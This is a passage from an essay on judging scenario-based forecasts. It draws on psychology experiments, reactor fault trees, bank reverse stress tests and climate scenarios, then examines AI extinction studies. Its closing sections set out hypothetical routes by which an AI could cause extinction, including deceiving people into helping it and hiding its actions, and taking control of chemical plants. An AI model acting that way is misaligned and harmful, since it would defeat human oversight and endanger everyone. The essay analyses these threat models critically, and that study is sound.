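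Tversky and Kahneman found that a cause or motive tends to have this effect when it explains the event reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to people straight away. For most newspaper readers, an AI tricking a laboratory worker into making a virus meets all three conditions. We should therefore expect Larsen's story to raise their estimates, whether or not higher estimates are justified.

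The fallacy probably arises because people confuse two probabilities. They find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are to happen. Students who committed the fallacy in one version of the heart attack problem estimated, on average, that 45% of the surveyed men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Another group was asked what share of the men over 55 had had one, and their average estimate was 59%. Because the figures differ, the first group hadn't simply answered the second group's question by mistake. Tversky and Kahneman think people anchor on the higher conditional figure, which raises their estimate of both happening. Similarly, a reader who thinks an engineered virus could well kill millions once released may carry some of that confidence over to the whole scenario, including the step in which someone releases it.

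Changing the questions can remove much of the error. When asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 31% when the experimenters also asked what percentage of the men were over 55. It was 25% when they instead asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11% when they made both changes. A forecaster can use the same method by asking in how many of 100 futures an AI company loses control of a system, and in how many of the same 100 it loses control and a virus also follows. However, the students were estimating facts about ordinary men, and a forecaster has no set of 100 futures to survey.

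Training in statistics helped with some problems too. In a group of advanced Stanford undergraduates who had taken a statistics course, only 28% made the mistake in the percentage version. But training made little difference on the paper's most famous problem unless the wording made the logic obvious. This problem described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and most people judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller.

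Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce these errors, and they acknowledge that the error rates are not an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. We can't use their results to estimate what share of people who read about AI make the mistake. But the results make it hard to treat a scenario's persuasiveness as evidence, since people who use scenarios for a living were persuaded by one in a way that makes no sense.

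They also point out that the scenario method can lead forecasters to underestimate some disasters. If two outcomes are equally probable, the method favours the one that follows from a single series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over the one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. If an AI catastrophe is most likely to result from one of a thousand obscure accidents, a forecaster who looks for one plausible scenario will underestimate it.

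### Missing branches

Listing many routes to failure instead of writing one story creates a different problem, because people don't notice what the list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. They asked people, including experienced garage mechanics, to imagine 100 such failures and divide them among the diagram's branches, which included faulty ignition, fuel problems, vandalism and a last branch for all other problems.

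Some mechanics saw a fault tree with three of its main branches missing. The failures on those branches belonged under "all other problems", but the mechanics increased that category by only about half as much as they should have. People who weren't mechanics missed even more. In a hypothetical case where the missing branches accounted for 40 of 100 failures, the mechanics would have moved about 20 of them to "all other problems" and attributed the other 20 to the branches they could still see.

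Fischhoff and colleagues found that dividing a branch into smaller ones made people consider it more important, even when nothing was missing. An author who splits engineered viruses into five kinds but leaves power failures as one item may therefore unintentionally make viruses look like the larger danger.

Participants knew that the car hadn't started, so the experiment tested how people divide a failure among possible causes. But forecasters who add up the probabilities of the routes they have listed will get too low a total if they don't allow for missing ones. Working backward can therefore lead them to understate a risk, which critics who say the method exaggerates risks rarely mention. Lists that start from a good outcome, such as Cappelen and colleagues' four survival stories, probably mislead readers in the same way, by making survival look too unlikely.

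People can also underestimate a danger after seeing accurate probabilities for its causes. Across seven main experiments and six supplementary ones, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that telling people the probabilities of the pathways to an outcome lowered their estimates of how likely the outcome was. This seems to happen because each pathway is necessarily less likely than the outcome, and people shift their estimates toward the smaller numbers.

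This complicates the natural remedy, which is to put a probability on each path. Suppose the engineer tells the town council that its bridge has a 5% chance of collapsing, including 2% from scour. If the councillors react like the people in these experiments, hearing the 2% figure may make them less worried about a collapse. A vivid path with no numbers could make them more worried about the same bridge.

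### Experts who took every scenario seriously

The Istanbul forecasters each judged a single future. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting political predictions from experts, had experts consider sets of possible futures of which only one could come true. He describes these exercises in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When the experts broke the futures down into more detailed scenarios, the probabilities they gave added up to more than 100%.

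An expert can easily give incompatible outcomes probabilities that total more than 100%. For example, she might find a plausible story for each of four incompatible futures for a country and give each a 40% chance. Each estimate looks reasonable on its own, so she may not notice the mistake until she adds them up and gets 160%.

The exercise most affected the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and are ready to change their minds. Hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, were less affected because they tended to dismiss scenarios that didn't fit it. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but the openness that helped them predict events also led them to find too many stories believable.

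Adding up the probabilities is an easy way to catch the error, but only if the author has listed good futures as well as bad ones. Five routes to extinction at 10% each add up to 50%, which is a valid total. The author may notice that these estimates are too high only when she tries to fit every way of avoiding extinction into the remaining 50%.

### Premortems and the missing 30%

Project managers imagine disasters on purpose, although the evidence so far seems to count against doing so. In a typical premortem, each team member writes down reasons for the imagined failure, the members take turns reading their reasons aloud, and the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

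In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the technique, supports it with 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that imagining that an event has already happened increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Managers often repeat this claim.

Mitchell and her colleagues don't seem to have found that. In *The premortem*, Collins compares this sentence with the research and reports that people who imagined an outcome as certain gave about 30% more reasons than people who imagined that it might happen. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were, so if a team goes from ten reasons to thirteen, all three new ones could be wrong.

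The difference hardly matters to a manager who wants a long list of things to check, but it matters a great deal to a forecaster. The correct version of the finding gives some support to the complaint about fixed endings, because the researchers could have got extra reasons for a success as well as for a failure.

Collins calls the academic literature on premortems thin and describes two later experiments. In the first, from 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons, did. When the students then thought of solutions, the premortem group's confidence rose the most.

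Planners tend to be overconfident, so lowering their confidence probably helps them. But nobody carried out the plan, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the students' judgments became more accurate. Their confidence fell and then recovered as they thought, although they learned nothing new about the lockdown.

In the second experiment, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) trained small teams, drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in either brainstorming or premortems. Every team worked on the same project, which was based on a historical case and involved adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and suggest changes. Senior faculty then scored the results for creativity and for plausibility or usefulness. They also looked for the unexpected and potentially catastrophic problems that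 people had missed in the historical case.

The premortem teams found more risks that were creative and plausible, and they were better at finding the problems that had actually occurred. This is the best evidence here that starting from failure can help people find real dangers, but it comes from a single project, and the teams looked for risks without estimating how likely each one was. A team that lists thirty risks, two of which come true, has done well at finding real problems, but its forecast would be poor if it had called all thirty likely.

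A premortem may help partly by making it easier for people to say what they already know, which has little to do with imagination. Collins retells one of Klein's examples, in which a military team was building software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, someone who had said nothing until then pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. An author writing alone about the end of the world doesn't get this benefit, because she has no colleagues who are holding back what they know.

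Premortems also seem to bias people toward certain causes of failure. *Problems with Premortems* (2021), a summary of several experiments, confirms that the technique reduces overconfidence, but it also describes participants blaming their imagined failures on bad luck or the weather more than on their own skill and effort. If people at AI companies do the same, their scenarios will feature reckless rivals and foreign spies more often than their own mistakes.

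Evidence from real projects is more favourable. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River nuclear site and recommended the technique as a best practice. However, this was an industry review rather than a controlled experiment, so careful teams might have found the same risks without a premortem.

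Knowing about a risk doesn't always lead people to act on it, either. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams with a total of 68 members. The teams identified an average of 17.8 reasons their games might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent failure. Many of the reasons concerned complexity, such as having too many levels, yet few teams simplified their games.

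### Judging a story after reading it

A premortem can help a manager because imagining failure exaggerates its likelihood, which offsets her initial overconfidence in the plan. Someone reading about AI catastrophe may start with too little fear or too much, so the same exaggeration could improve or worsen her judgment.

An experimenter can measure how much a particular AI story changes readers' estimates of the chance of human extinction by dividing readers at random into three groups. One group reads about the duped laboratory worker, another reads an equally detailed story in which AI does no great harm, and the third reads nothing. Everyone then gives an estimate. If the first group's estimates are the highest, the story raised them. The experiment wouldn't show which group is closest to the truth. The first group could be, if the readers who saw no story had never considered viruses.

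The Istanbul experiment has the same limit. The two averages, 0.14% and 0.47%, cannot both be right, but deciding which to change requires some knowledge of Poland as well as logic. The analysts could cut the second to below 0.14% or raise the first to at least 0.47%. If they trusted the second figure and thought that half of the ways relations might break down began with an invasion of Poland, they would have to raise the first to 0.94%, nearly seven times what they gave.

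A reader can write down her estimate before opening the scenario, so that she at least knows how much the scenario changed it. She can also try to explain why the catastrophe might not happen. Psychologists have found that explaining other outcomes can reduce the bias, provided that those outcomes are fairly easy to imagine. A good future with AI may be hard to imagine, because it would consist mostly of things not going wrong, and few people write stories about that.

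Sceptics need the same precautions. A world in which AI is one more useful technology is easy to imagine because it looks like the one we live in, and that ease is no better evidence than Larsen's. Showing that someone holds a belief for a bad reason doesn't show that the belief is false. Carter won, for example, even though imagining his victory gave Carroll's students no good reason to become more confident of it.

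## How backward methods have fared in reactors, banks and climate science

A reactor engineer who starts from a meltdown can be misled by her imagination as easily as the forecasters in Istanbul. But pumps, valves and generators break in ordinary use, so she can count their failures instead of relying on how easily she can picture them. Banks likewise have long records of market prices, and climate scientists have records of emissions. All three fields have worked backward from bad outcomes long enough to show where the method helps and where it misleads.

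### Building a fault tree

Suppose a reactor needs water pumped into its core in an emergency. The engineer starts her fault tree with the failure, "no water reaches the core", and asks what could directly cause it. A valve in the only pipe could stick shut, both pumps could break, or the pumps could have no electricity. Any one of these is enough, so she joins them to the failure with an OR gate.

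She then asks the same question about each cause. Either pump can do the job alone, so pumps A and B must both break, which she draws as an AND gate. Losing electricity also needs an AND gate, because a diesel generator takes over if the grid fails.

A *cut set* is any combination of faults that causes the failure at the top of the tree. Two broken pumps and a failed diesel form a cut set because together they stop water from reaching the core, but the broken pumps alone would be enough. A *minimal cut set* contains only the faults that are needed, so repairing any one of them would let the water through. This tree has three minimal cut sets, shown here with invented probabilities.

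| Minimal cut set | Chance of each fault | Chance of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Valve sticks | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Pump A and pump B break | 1 in 100 each | 0.01% |
| Grid and diesel fail | 1 in 100 and 1 in 20 | 0.05% |

Together they give a 0.07% chance of failure in each emergency, or about 1 in 1,400. (Adding them double-counts the rare cases where two sets occur together, but this hardly changes the total.) The engineer can use these figures to decide what to buy. A second diesel as reliable as the first would cut the total by about two thirds, while a third pump would cut it by only a seventh.

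Multiplying the pumps' probabilities assumes that they break independently. But a mechanic who uses the wrong grease on both may cause them to break together. If one in ten pump failures has a cause that disables both, the chance of losing both pumps rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%, and the chance of the whole failure more than doubles. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and it is easy to miss because each pump's record looks fine.

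### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, was the first full-scale use of this method on reactors. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely. A 1957 study had estimated how bad a large accident could be, but nobody then thought they could calculate the probability of one.

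By 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault trees that could be applied to reactor accidents. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock recounts how Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission led a three-year, $3 million project. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. No commercial reactor had melted down, so they had nothing to check the figure against.

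Critics attacked the calculations so fiercely that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which included both past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. They observed that WASH-1400 kept only the sequences that ended in a melted core and discarded the many others.

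That is the same selection the bridge engineer made when she dropped the divers and the rock. It does much less harm in a fault tree because the probabilities come from outside the tree. The estimated probability that a pump will fail to start is based on all attempts to start one, including the vast majority that succeeded, so an engineer can't change it by choosing to work backward from a meltdown.

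Lewis and colleagues were much more critical of the numbers. WASH-1400 claimed its results were accurate to within a factor of five. They thought this range was too narrow, but couldn't say what the factor should be, or whether the study's estimate of the chance of a meltdown was too high or too low. The study probably underestimated common-cause failures, but it also gave operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Lewis also said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he had no reason to think the study overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it greatly understated the uncertainty.

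WASH-1400's worst calculation estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. If each rod fails once in 10,000 attempts and they fail independently, the probability is one in a trillion. If one in every hundred single failures also makes the other two rods fail, it is one in a million. The study treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, which is one in a billion. The ordinary average would have been about one in two million, or 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind."

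They preferred an estimate based on an actual failure. During a test, operators of an American-designed reactor in Germany had found its shutdown system inoperable, the one such failure in 659 reactor-years of experience. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system would be broken when needed was about 6 in 100,000, four to five times WASH-1400's estimate. Nobody was hurt in Germany, but the failed test was better evidence than the geometric mean of two guesses.

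Lewis and colleagues accepted expert judgment in principle. They pointed out that racetrack odds are subjective probabilities and match the results remarkably well over time. WASH-1400's experts had judged individual steps that they knew from experience, rather than guessing the overall chance of a meltdown. But the reviewers advised extra caution where there was no experience at all, as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. The same caution applies to a story about superintelligent AI, because experts have little or no experience with most of its steps.

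They also questioned the team's decision to extend its results from the two reactors it had studied in detail to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump cut-out that, by the study's own calculations, made a meltdown ten times less likely in one type of accident. Many of the other reactors didn't have this cut-out.

The group also worried about missing branches, which had fooled Fischhoff's mechanics. No fault tree can include everything, so they asked whether WASH-1400 had left out any accident sequence big enough to double the total risk. Nobody had found one in the three years since publication, which reassured some members, but others had what they called a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could sum the known and unknown sequences well enough to be confident that the risk was far below the limit set by experience.

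Researchers at the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, disagreed about the numbers. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, WASH-1400 had more likely overstated the risk than understated it, and any understatement was by a factor of less than four.

### Three Mile Island and the count since

The NRC accepted the Lewis report in January 1979 and disowned WASH-1400's executive summary, which had presented the low probabilities far too confidently. Two months later, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and much of the core melted.

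WASH-1400 had identified small leaks of coolant and human error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The method had therefore identified a real danger in advance. This is better evidence than a lucky entry on a long list would be, because the study had singled out these dangers as among the most important.

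The Three Mile Island accident suggests that the study's estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years was too low. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied about a 2.5% chance that a meltdown would have happened. If the true rate were five times higher, at the edge of the study's stated uncertainty, the chance would have been about 12%. But Three Mile Island was only a partial meltdown, and a single accident can't show how much too low the estimate was.

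The longer record fits WASH-1400's estimate better. American reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one such accident. WASH-1400's rate implies 0.25 accidents over that period, and a 22% chance of at least one. But by the usual 95% standard, that record is compatible with any true rate between about one accident per 900 reactor-years and one per 200,000, so nearly half a century of additional data has done little to settle the argument.

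Worldwide, five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At the rate estimated in WASH-1400, one would be expected. The comparison is rough, since the Chernobyl reactor was very different in design from those in the study. Also, a single tsunami flooded the Fukushima site and knocked out backup power to all three reactors. A forecaster who treated the three as independent would have thought severe damage to all of them at once almost impossible.

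People also act on the forecast, which makes it harder to test. In one of the two reactors it studied, WASH-1400 traced the largest share of the meltdown risk to a check valve, which lets water flow only one way. By 1978 the problem had been dealt with in the reactors it affected. If those reactors never melt down, the study may still have been right about the valve, and acting on it may have helped prevent a meltdown.

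Engineers can learn faster from near misses. Lewis and colleagues urged the NRC to analyse possible precursors of accidents as they appeared, and the NRC started a programme to do this in 1979. An analyst takes the plant's model, marks whatever failed as failed, and recalculates the risk. In the small fault tree above, suppose an inspector finds that pump A doesn't work. The chance of losing both pumps becomes the chance of losing pump B, so the total rises from 0.07% to 1.06%. The risk was about 15 times as high while pump A was broken, even though no accident happened. Engineers also add the failure to the record they use to estimate how often pumps break.

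A near miss helps only if someone learns from it. In September 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the open valve in time. The operators at Three Mile Island had not been warned about the incident.

Near-miss analysis still relies on the model for the steps that didn't happen. If the fault tree omits a route to disaster, a fault that nearly led to disaster by that route can look harmless. Researchers have also drawn fault trees for an AI takeover. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) suspect that such trees are too simple on their own, because the danger also depends on economics and politics.

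### Finding a bank's most probable failure

In an ordinary stress test, a bank takes a scenario such as a recession and works out how much it would lose, while a reverse stress test starts from the loss and works back to scenarios that could cause it. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, recommended reverse stress tests in 2009 to uncover hidden risks. According to *Reverse stress testing interbank networks* (2017), individual banks in the UK and the EU must run them.

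Many combinations of shocks could break a bank, so anyone testing it has to choose among them. In *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026) look for the most probable combination that does enough damage, rather than, say, the most vivid one. They call it the *design point*, a structural engineering term for the most likely way a structure could fail.

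A hypothetical bank loses 3x + 4y when property prices fall by x and interest rates rise by y, and it fails if the loss reaches 10. Both x and y are measured in standard deviations, a unit of how much something typically varies. They are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero.

How likely the shocks are to land near a particular pair of values depends on the probability density there, which is proportional to

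exp(−(x² + y²) / 2)

The density falls with distance from (0, 0), where nothing unusual has happened, so the most likely failure is the point on the line 3x + 4y = 10 that is closest to (0, 0). The shortest path from (0, 0) to the line meets it at a right angle, so x and y are in the ratio 3 to 4. Substituting x = 3t and y = 4t gives 9t + 16t = 10, so t = 0.4, x = 1.2 and y = 1.6. The bank's most likely failure combines a moderate fall in property prices with a moderate rise in interest rates.

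A property crash with x = 3.33 and y = 0 would also cost the bank 10, but its density is about 35 times lower because x² + y² is 11.1 instead of 4. A storyteller might still prefer it because it has a single dramatic cause. Both scenarios are possible and both end in failure, so a reader who had only the stories could easily choose the less likely one.

The bank's probability of failure covers every combination of shocks that would break it, not only the design point. Its total loss has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a loss of 10 is two standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of losing at least that much is about 2.3%.

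Hurlin and colleagues also give each scenario a plausibility score, which is the probability of a combination of shocks at least as far from normal as this one, in any direction. The design point above scores 13.5%, although the bank's chance of failure is only 2.3%, because most shocks of that size wouldn't break the bank and some would make it money. The score also depends on how many factors the modeller includes. Adding eight factors that have no effect on the bank would raise the score to 95% and leave the chance of failure unchanged. The score is useful for comparing scenarios within one model, but it can be far from the chance of failure.

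All of these answers are only as accurate as the distribution fitted to the data. If property prices tended to fall when interest rates rose, giving x and y a correlation of 0.5 instead of making them independent, the chance of failure would more than double, to 5%. The shape of the curve matters even more for a stronger bank. Suppose it fails only at a loss of 25, five standard deviations above the mean. The normal distribution puts the chance at about 1 in 3.5 million. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same standard deviation but makes extreme events more common, puts it at about 1 in 600. Yet the two curves give similar chances of a loss of at least 10, at 2.3% and 2.0%. A bank with a short history and no losses near 25 would struggle to tell which curve was right.

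In *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, Zhou and Nolde (2024) met this problem in real currency portfolios. They had 3,078 daily observations from August 2008 to June 2020, and they warn that such records may not contain the extreme losses a bank most wants to know about. They also say that normal and closely related distributions are unlikely to fit when a portfolio depends on many currencies.

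Zhou and Nolde studied a portfolio that usually lost money when the exchange-rate series for the Canadian dollar rose, but in a second group of observations it lost money when the series fell. Most of that second group came from December 2015 to February 2016 and from March to June 2020, at the start of the pandemic. A search for the single most probable failure would have found only one of these patterns, so Zhou and Nolde split the data and searched each part separately. Hurlin and colleagues likewise recommend reporting other scenarios that are nearly as probable as the design point.

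### What the European banks produced

In its 2026 *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*, the European Central Bank (ECB) asked 110 banks to find geopolitical events that would reduce their main capital ratio by at least three percentage points. This ratio compares a bank's best-quality capital with its assets, weighted by risk. The ECB based the three-point threshold on past losses. Over the past 15 to 20 years, when a national banking sector lost capital in a given year, the median loss was about 2.25 to 2.5 points.

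A small mistake in setting the endpoint can greatly change the result. Hurlin and colleagues designed their method with the ECB's test in mind, but their formula reduces the ratio by 3% of its starting value instead of by three percentage points. A bank starting at 15% would therefore fail their test at 14.55%, not at the 12% the ECB meant. Their mathematics works with either threshold, but the most probable scenario for a 0.45-point loss is much milder than the one for a three-point loss.

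The banks described wars, sanctions, cyberattacks and interruptions to energy supplies. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to its business, not the most likely one, so the share of banks that mentioned such a conflict is not an estimate of its probability, and nobody can score the answers as forecasts.

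The ECB could still check the banks' simulations for consistency. Some had no clear connection to the loans most exposed to geopolitical trouble. Many banks also planned similar emergency measures, which may work less well if every bank takes them at once. Like the two pumps with the same mechanic, rescue plans that look reliable separately can fail together.

Some banks had to assume much larger shocks than others to reach the target. The ECB noted that if a bank needs a statistically implausible shock, either the bank is safe or its model isn't sensitive enough. So failing to find a plausible path to disaster is reassuring only if the model would have found one if it existed.

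Engineers with a good simulator can automate the search. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced *adaptive stress testing* in 2015 to look for flaws in a system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions. A learning algorithm controls the chance events in simulated flights, such as how the pilots respond. It receives a reward for bringing two aircraft dangerously close and a penalty for each unlikely event it uses. Over many attempts, it learns to search for the most probable sequence that ends in a near collision. The penalty applies to every improbable step, including the kind that could go unnoticed in a written story. The result still depends on the probabilities built into the simulator, and the search may miss a likelier sequence.

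### How RCP8.5 became a forecast

Climate scientists fixed their endpoints to save time. Climate modellers used to have to wait while economists wrote stories about future societies and then estimated emissions. Richard Moss and colleagues described a faster process in *Nature* in 2010. Researchers would choose several levels of warming effect for 2100, so that climate modellers could begin at once while others worked separately on the social and economic stories.

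The result was the four Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs. They are named after their approximate *radiative forcing* in 2100, which is 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5 watts per square metre. Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance since pre-industrial times. Many different societies could produce the same forcing, and researchers later published five stories, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, to combine with the forcing levels.

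Climate modelers still needed emissions to go with each level. For RCP8.5, these came from a scenario that assumed a large population, slow technical progress, heavy coal use and no climate policy. RCP8.5 was near the top of the range of published scenarios without climate policy, and nobody assigned it a probability.

RCP8.5 nevertheless came to be known as "business as usual". It was the only one of the four that assumed no climate policy, which made it a natural baseline for showing what a policy would achieve. It also suited researchers studying the effects of warming, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. By the time their results reached the newspapers, "if emissions follow RCP8.5" had often become "if we carry on as we are".

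Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this in *Nature* in 2020. They pointed out that RCP8.5 generally required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which exceeded some estimates of recoverable coal. They thought existing policies put the world on course for about 3°C of warming by 2100, which they still called catastrophic, rather than nearly 5°C. They accepted the physics linking the forcing to the warming but disputed a step on the path, which they could check against coal reserves and energy statistics.

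Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 the same year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of those in the scenario, and argued that the scenario remained useful for planning until mid-century. But the four pathways had hardly separated by 2020, so the match is little evidence of which one the world will be near in 2100.

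Other defenders argued, more convincingly, that greenhouse gases could reach the same high levels with less coal if warming releases more carbon from thawing permafrost and dying forests than models project. This is a good reason to keep studying very strong warming. A town deciding how high to build a sea wall may also want to know about an unlikely flood, but neither argument justifies calling the scenario business as usual.

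The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change noted in 2021 that the likelihood of emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 was considered low. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues proposed scenarios for the next generation of climate models in 2025 and published the final version in 2026. Their highest scenario has lower emissions than RCP8.5, whose emissions they now consider implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends.

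This doesn't show how likely RCP8.5 was in 2010. Perhaps the coal boom was always far-fetched, or perhaps cheap solar panels and climate policy prevented it, much as engineers dealt with WASH-1400's check valve. Rasmussen's team had at least published a probability for a meltdown and the failure rates behind it, so the Lewis group could find and explain the error in the control rod calculation. RCP8.5 came with no probability to correct, and critics took about a decade to challenge its label with the argument about coal.

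## Two AI catastrophe scenarios examined

Hausfather and Peters challenged RCP8.5 partly by asking whether the world had enough coal for it. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, the RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon asked the same kind of question about human extinction. They started from a world with no people left and checked whether AI could bring that about with nuclear weapons, diseases or greenhouse gases.

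A month earlier, a group led by a former OpenAI researcher had published the scenario *AI 2027*. It begins with unreliable AI assistants in 2025, and in one of its two endings AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The group says it wrote the scenario in chronological order, though critics often treat it as a story made to fit its ending. *AI 2027* is nearly all story, unlike RAND's study, which has a fixed ending and very little story.

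### Trying to describe an extinction

Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Humans seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to wipe out. One convincing scenario would disprove the hypothesis, so the three researchers, who were sceptical about AI doom, tried to write one.

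The team counted an outcome as extinction only if it killed every last person, which excluded a global catastrophe or the collapse of society that left survivors. They also asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. Someone who accepts all their findings could therefore still think extinction likely, or almost impossible because no AI will ever try to cause it. Forecasts often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 somewhere between 0 and 10%. Vermeer says the team doubted that such forecasts were much use to policymakers, and they didn't add one of their own.

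### Warheads, diseases and gases

Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Even if an AI could launch all of them, Vermeer expects some people would survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. People live too far apart for the warheads to hit everyone directly. Detonating them over the places with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team's conclusion that they "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction."

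Disease was harder to dismiss. An illness that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Getting down to 8,000 survivors would take a death rate of 99.9999%. However, he thinks nearly 100% lethality is probably achievable, so the required death rate alone doesn't make extinction impossible. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them too. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out.

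Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But industry can mass-produce greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. According to The Sociable, the team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear how AI would help cause it. A human organisation with enough factories and secrecy could attempt the same thing.

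The physical limits therefore count strongly against nuclear war as a way of killing everyone, but much less against disease or greenhouse gases. This is more informative than another vivid story, because the team's search for a way to kill everyone could have failed, and for nuclear weapons it did. The team checked each route against quantities they hadn't chosen, such as the number of warheads in the world, much as Bethe and Konopinski used the rate at which air loses heat to check whether the atmosphere could burn.

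But the team examined only three routes, so their analysis has the same weakness as a fault tree with missing branches. They also pointed out that someone trying to cause extinction might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A nuclear war could therefore contribute to extinction even if it couldn't kill everyone by itself.

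### What the AI would need

The team identified four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction. It would have to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants, and persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep running after the people who maintain its power stations and data centres were dead. Vermeer says an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, although he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

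In a fault tree, an AND gate would join these four requirements, so defenders would need to block only one. The last requirement looks particularly hard to meet today. The Sociable describes a scenario from the study in which drones spread a virus, and the infrastructure the AI depends on almost certainly shuts down once enough people have died.

The requirement for an objective is easier to meet than it looks, because a person could supply the objective. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' worries into people weaponising very powerful AI and people losing control of it. RAND concludes that extinction isn't plausible unless "an actor" intends it, and that actor could be a human with an obedient AI.

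Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That is convincing for the scenarios they studied, since secretly making hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas would have to be deliberate. But the team didn't examine the kind of AI Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, which would kill everyone as a side effect of remaking the planet for its own purposes.

It would also be a mistake to estimate the probability of each of the four requirements separately and multiply them. An AI good enough at persuasion could talk people into giving it control of the chemical plants, so those two requirements are not independent.

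Vermeer goes beyond the physics when he argues against halting AI development as a precaution. He says that people care a lot about AI's benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He may be right, but weighing the benefits against the risk requires at least a rough probability of catastrophe, and his team didn't estimate one. His other recommendations are easier to accept, because reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching for new diseases would help whether or not the danger came from AI.

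### Losing control first

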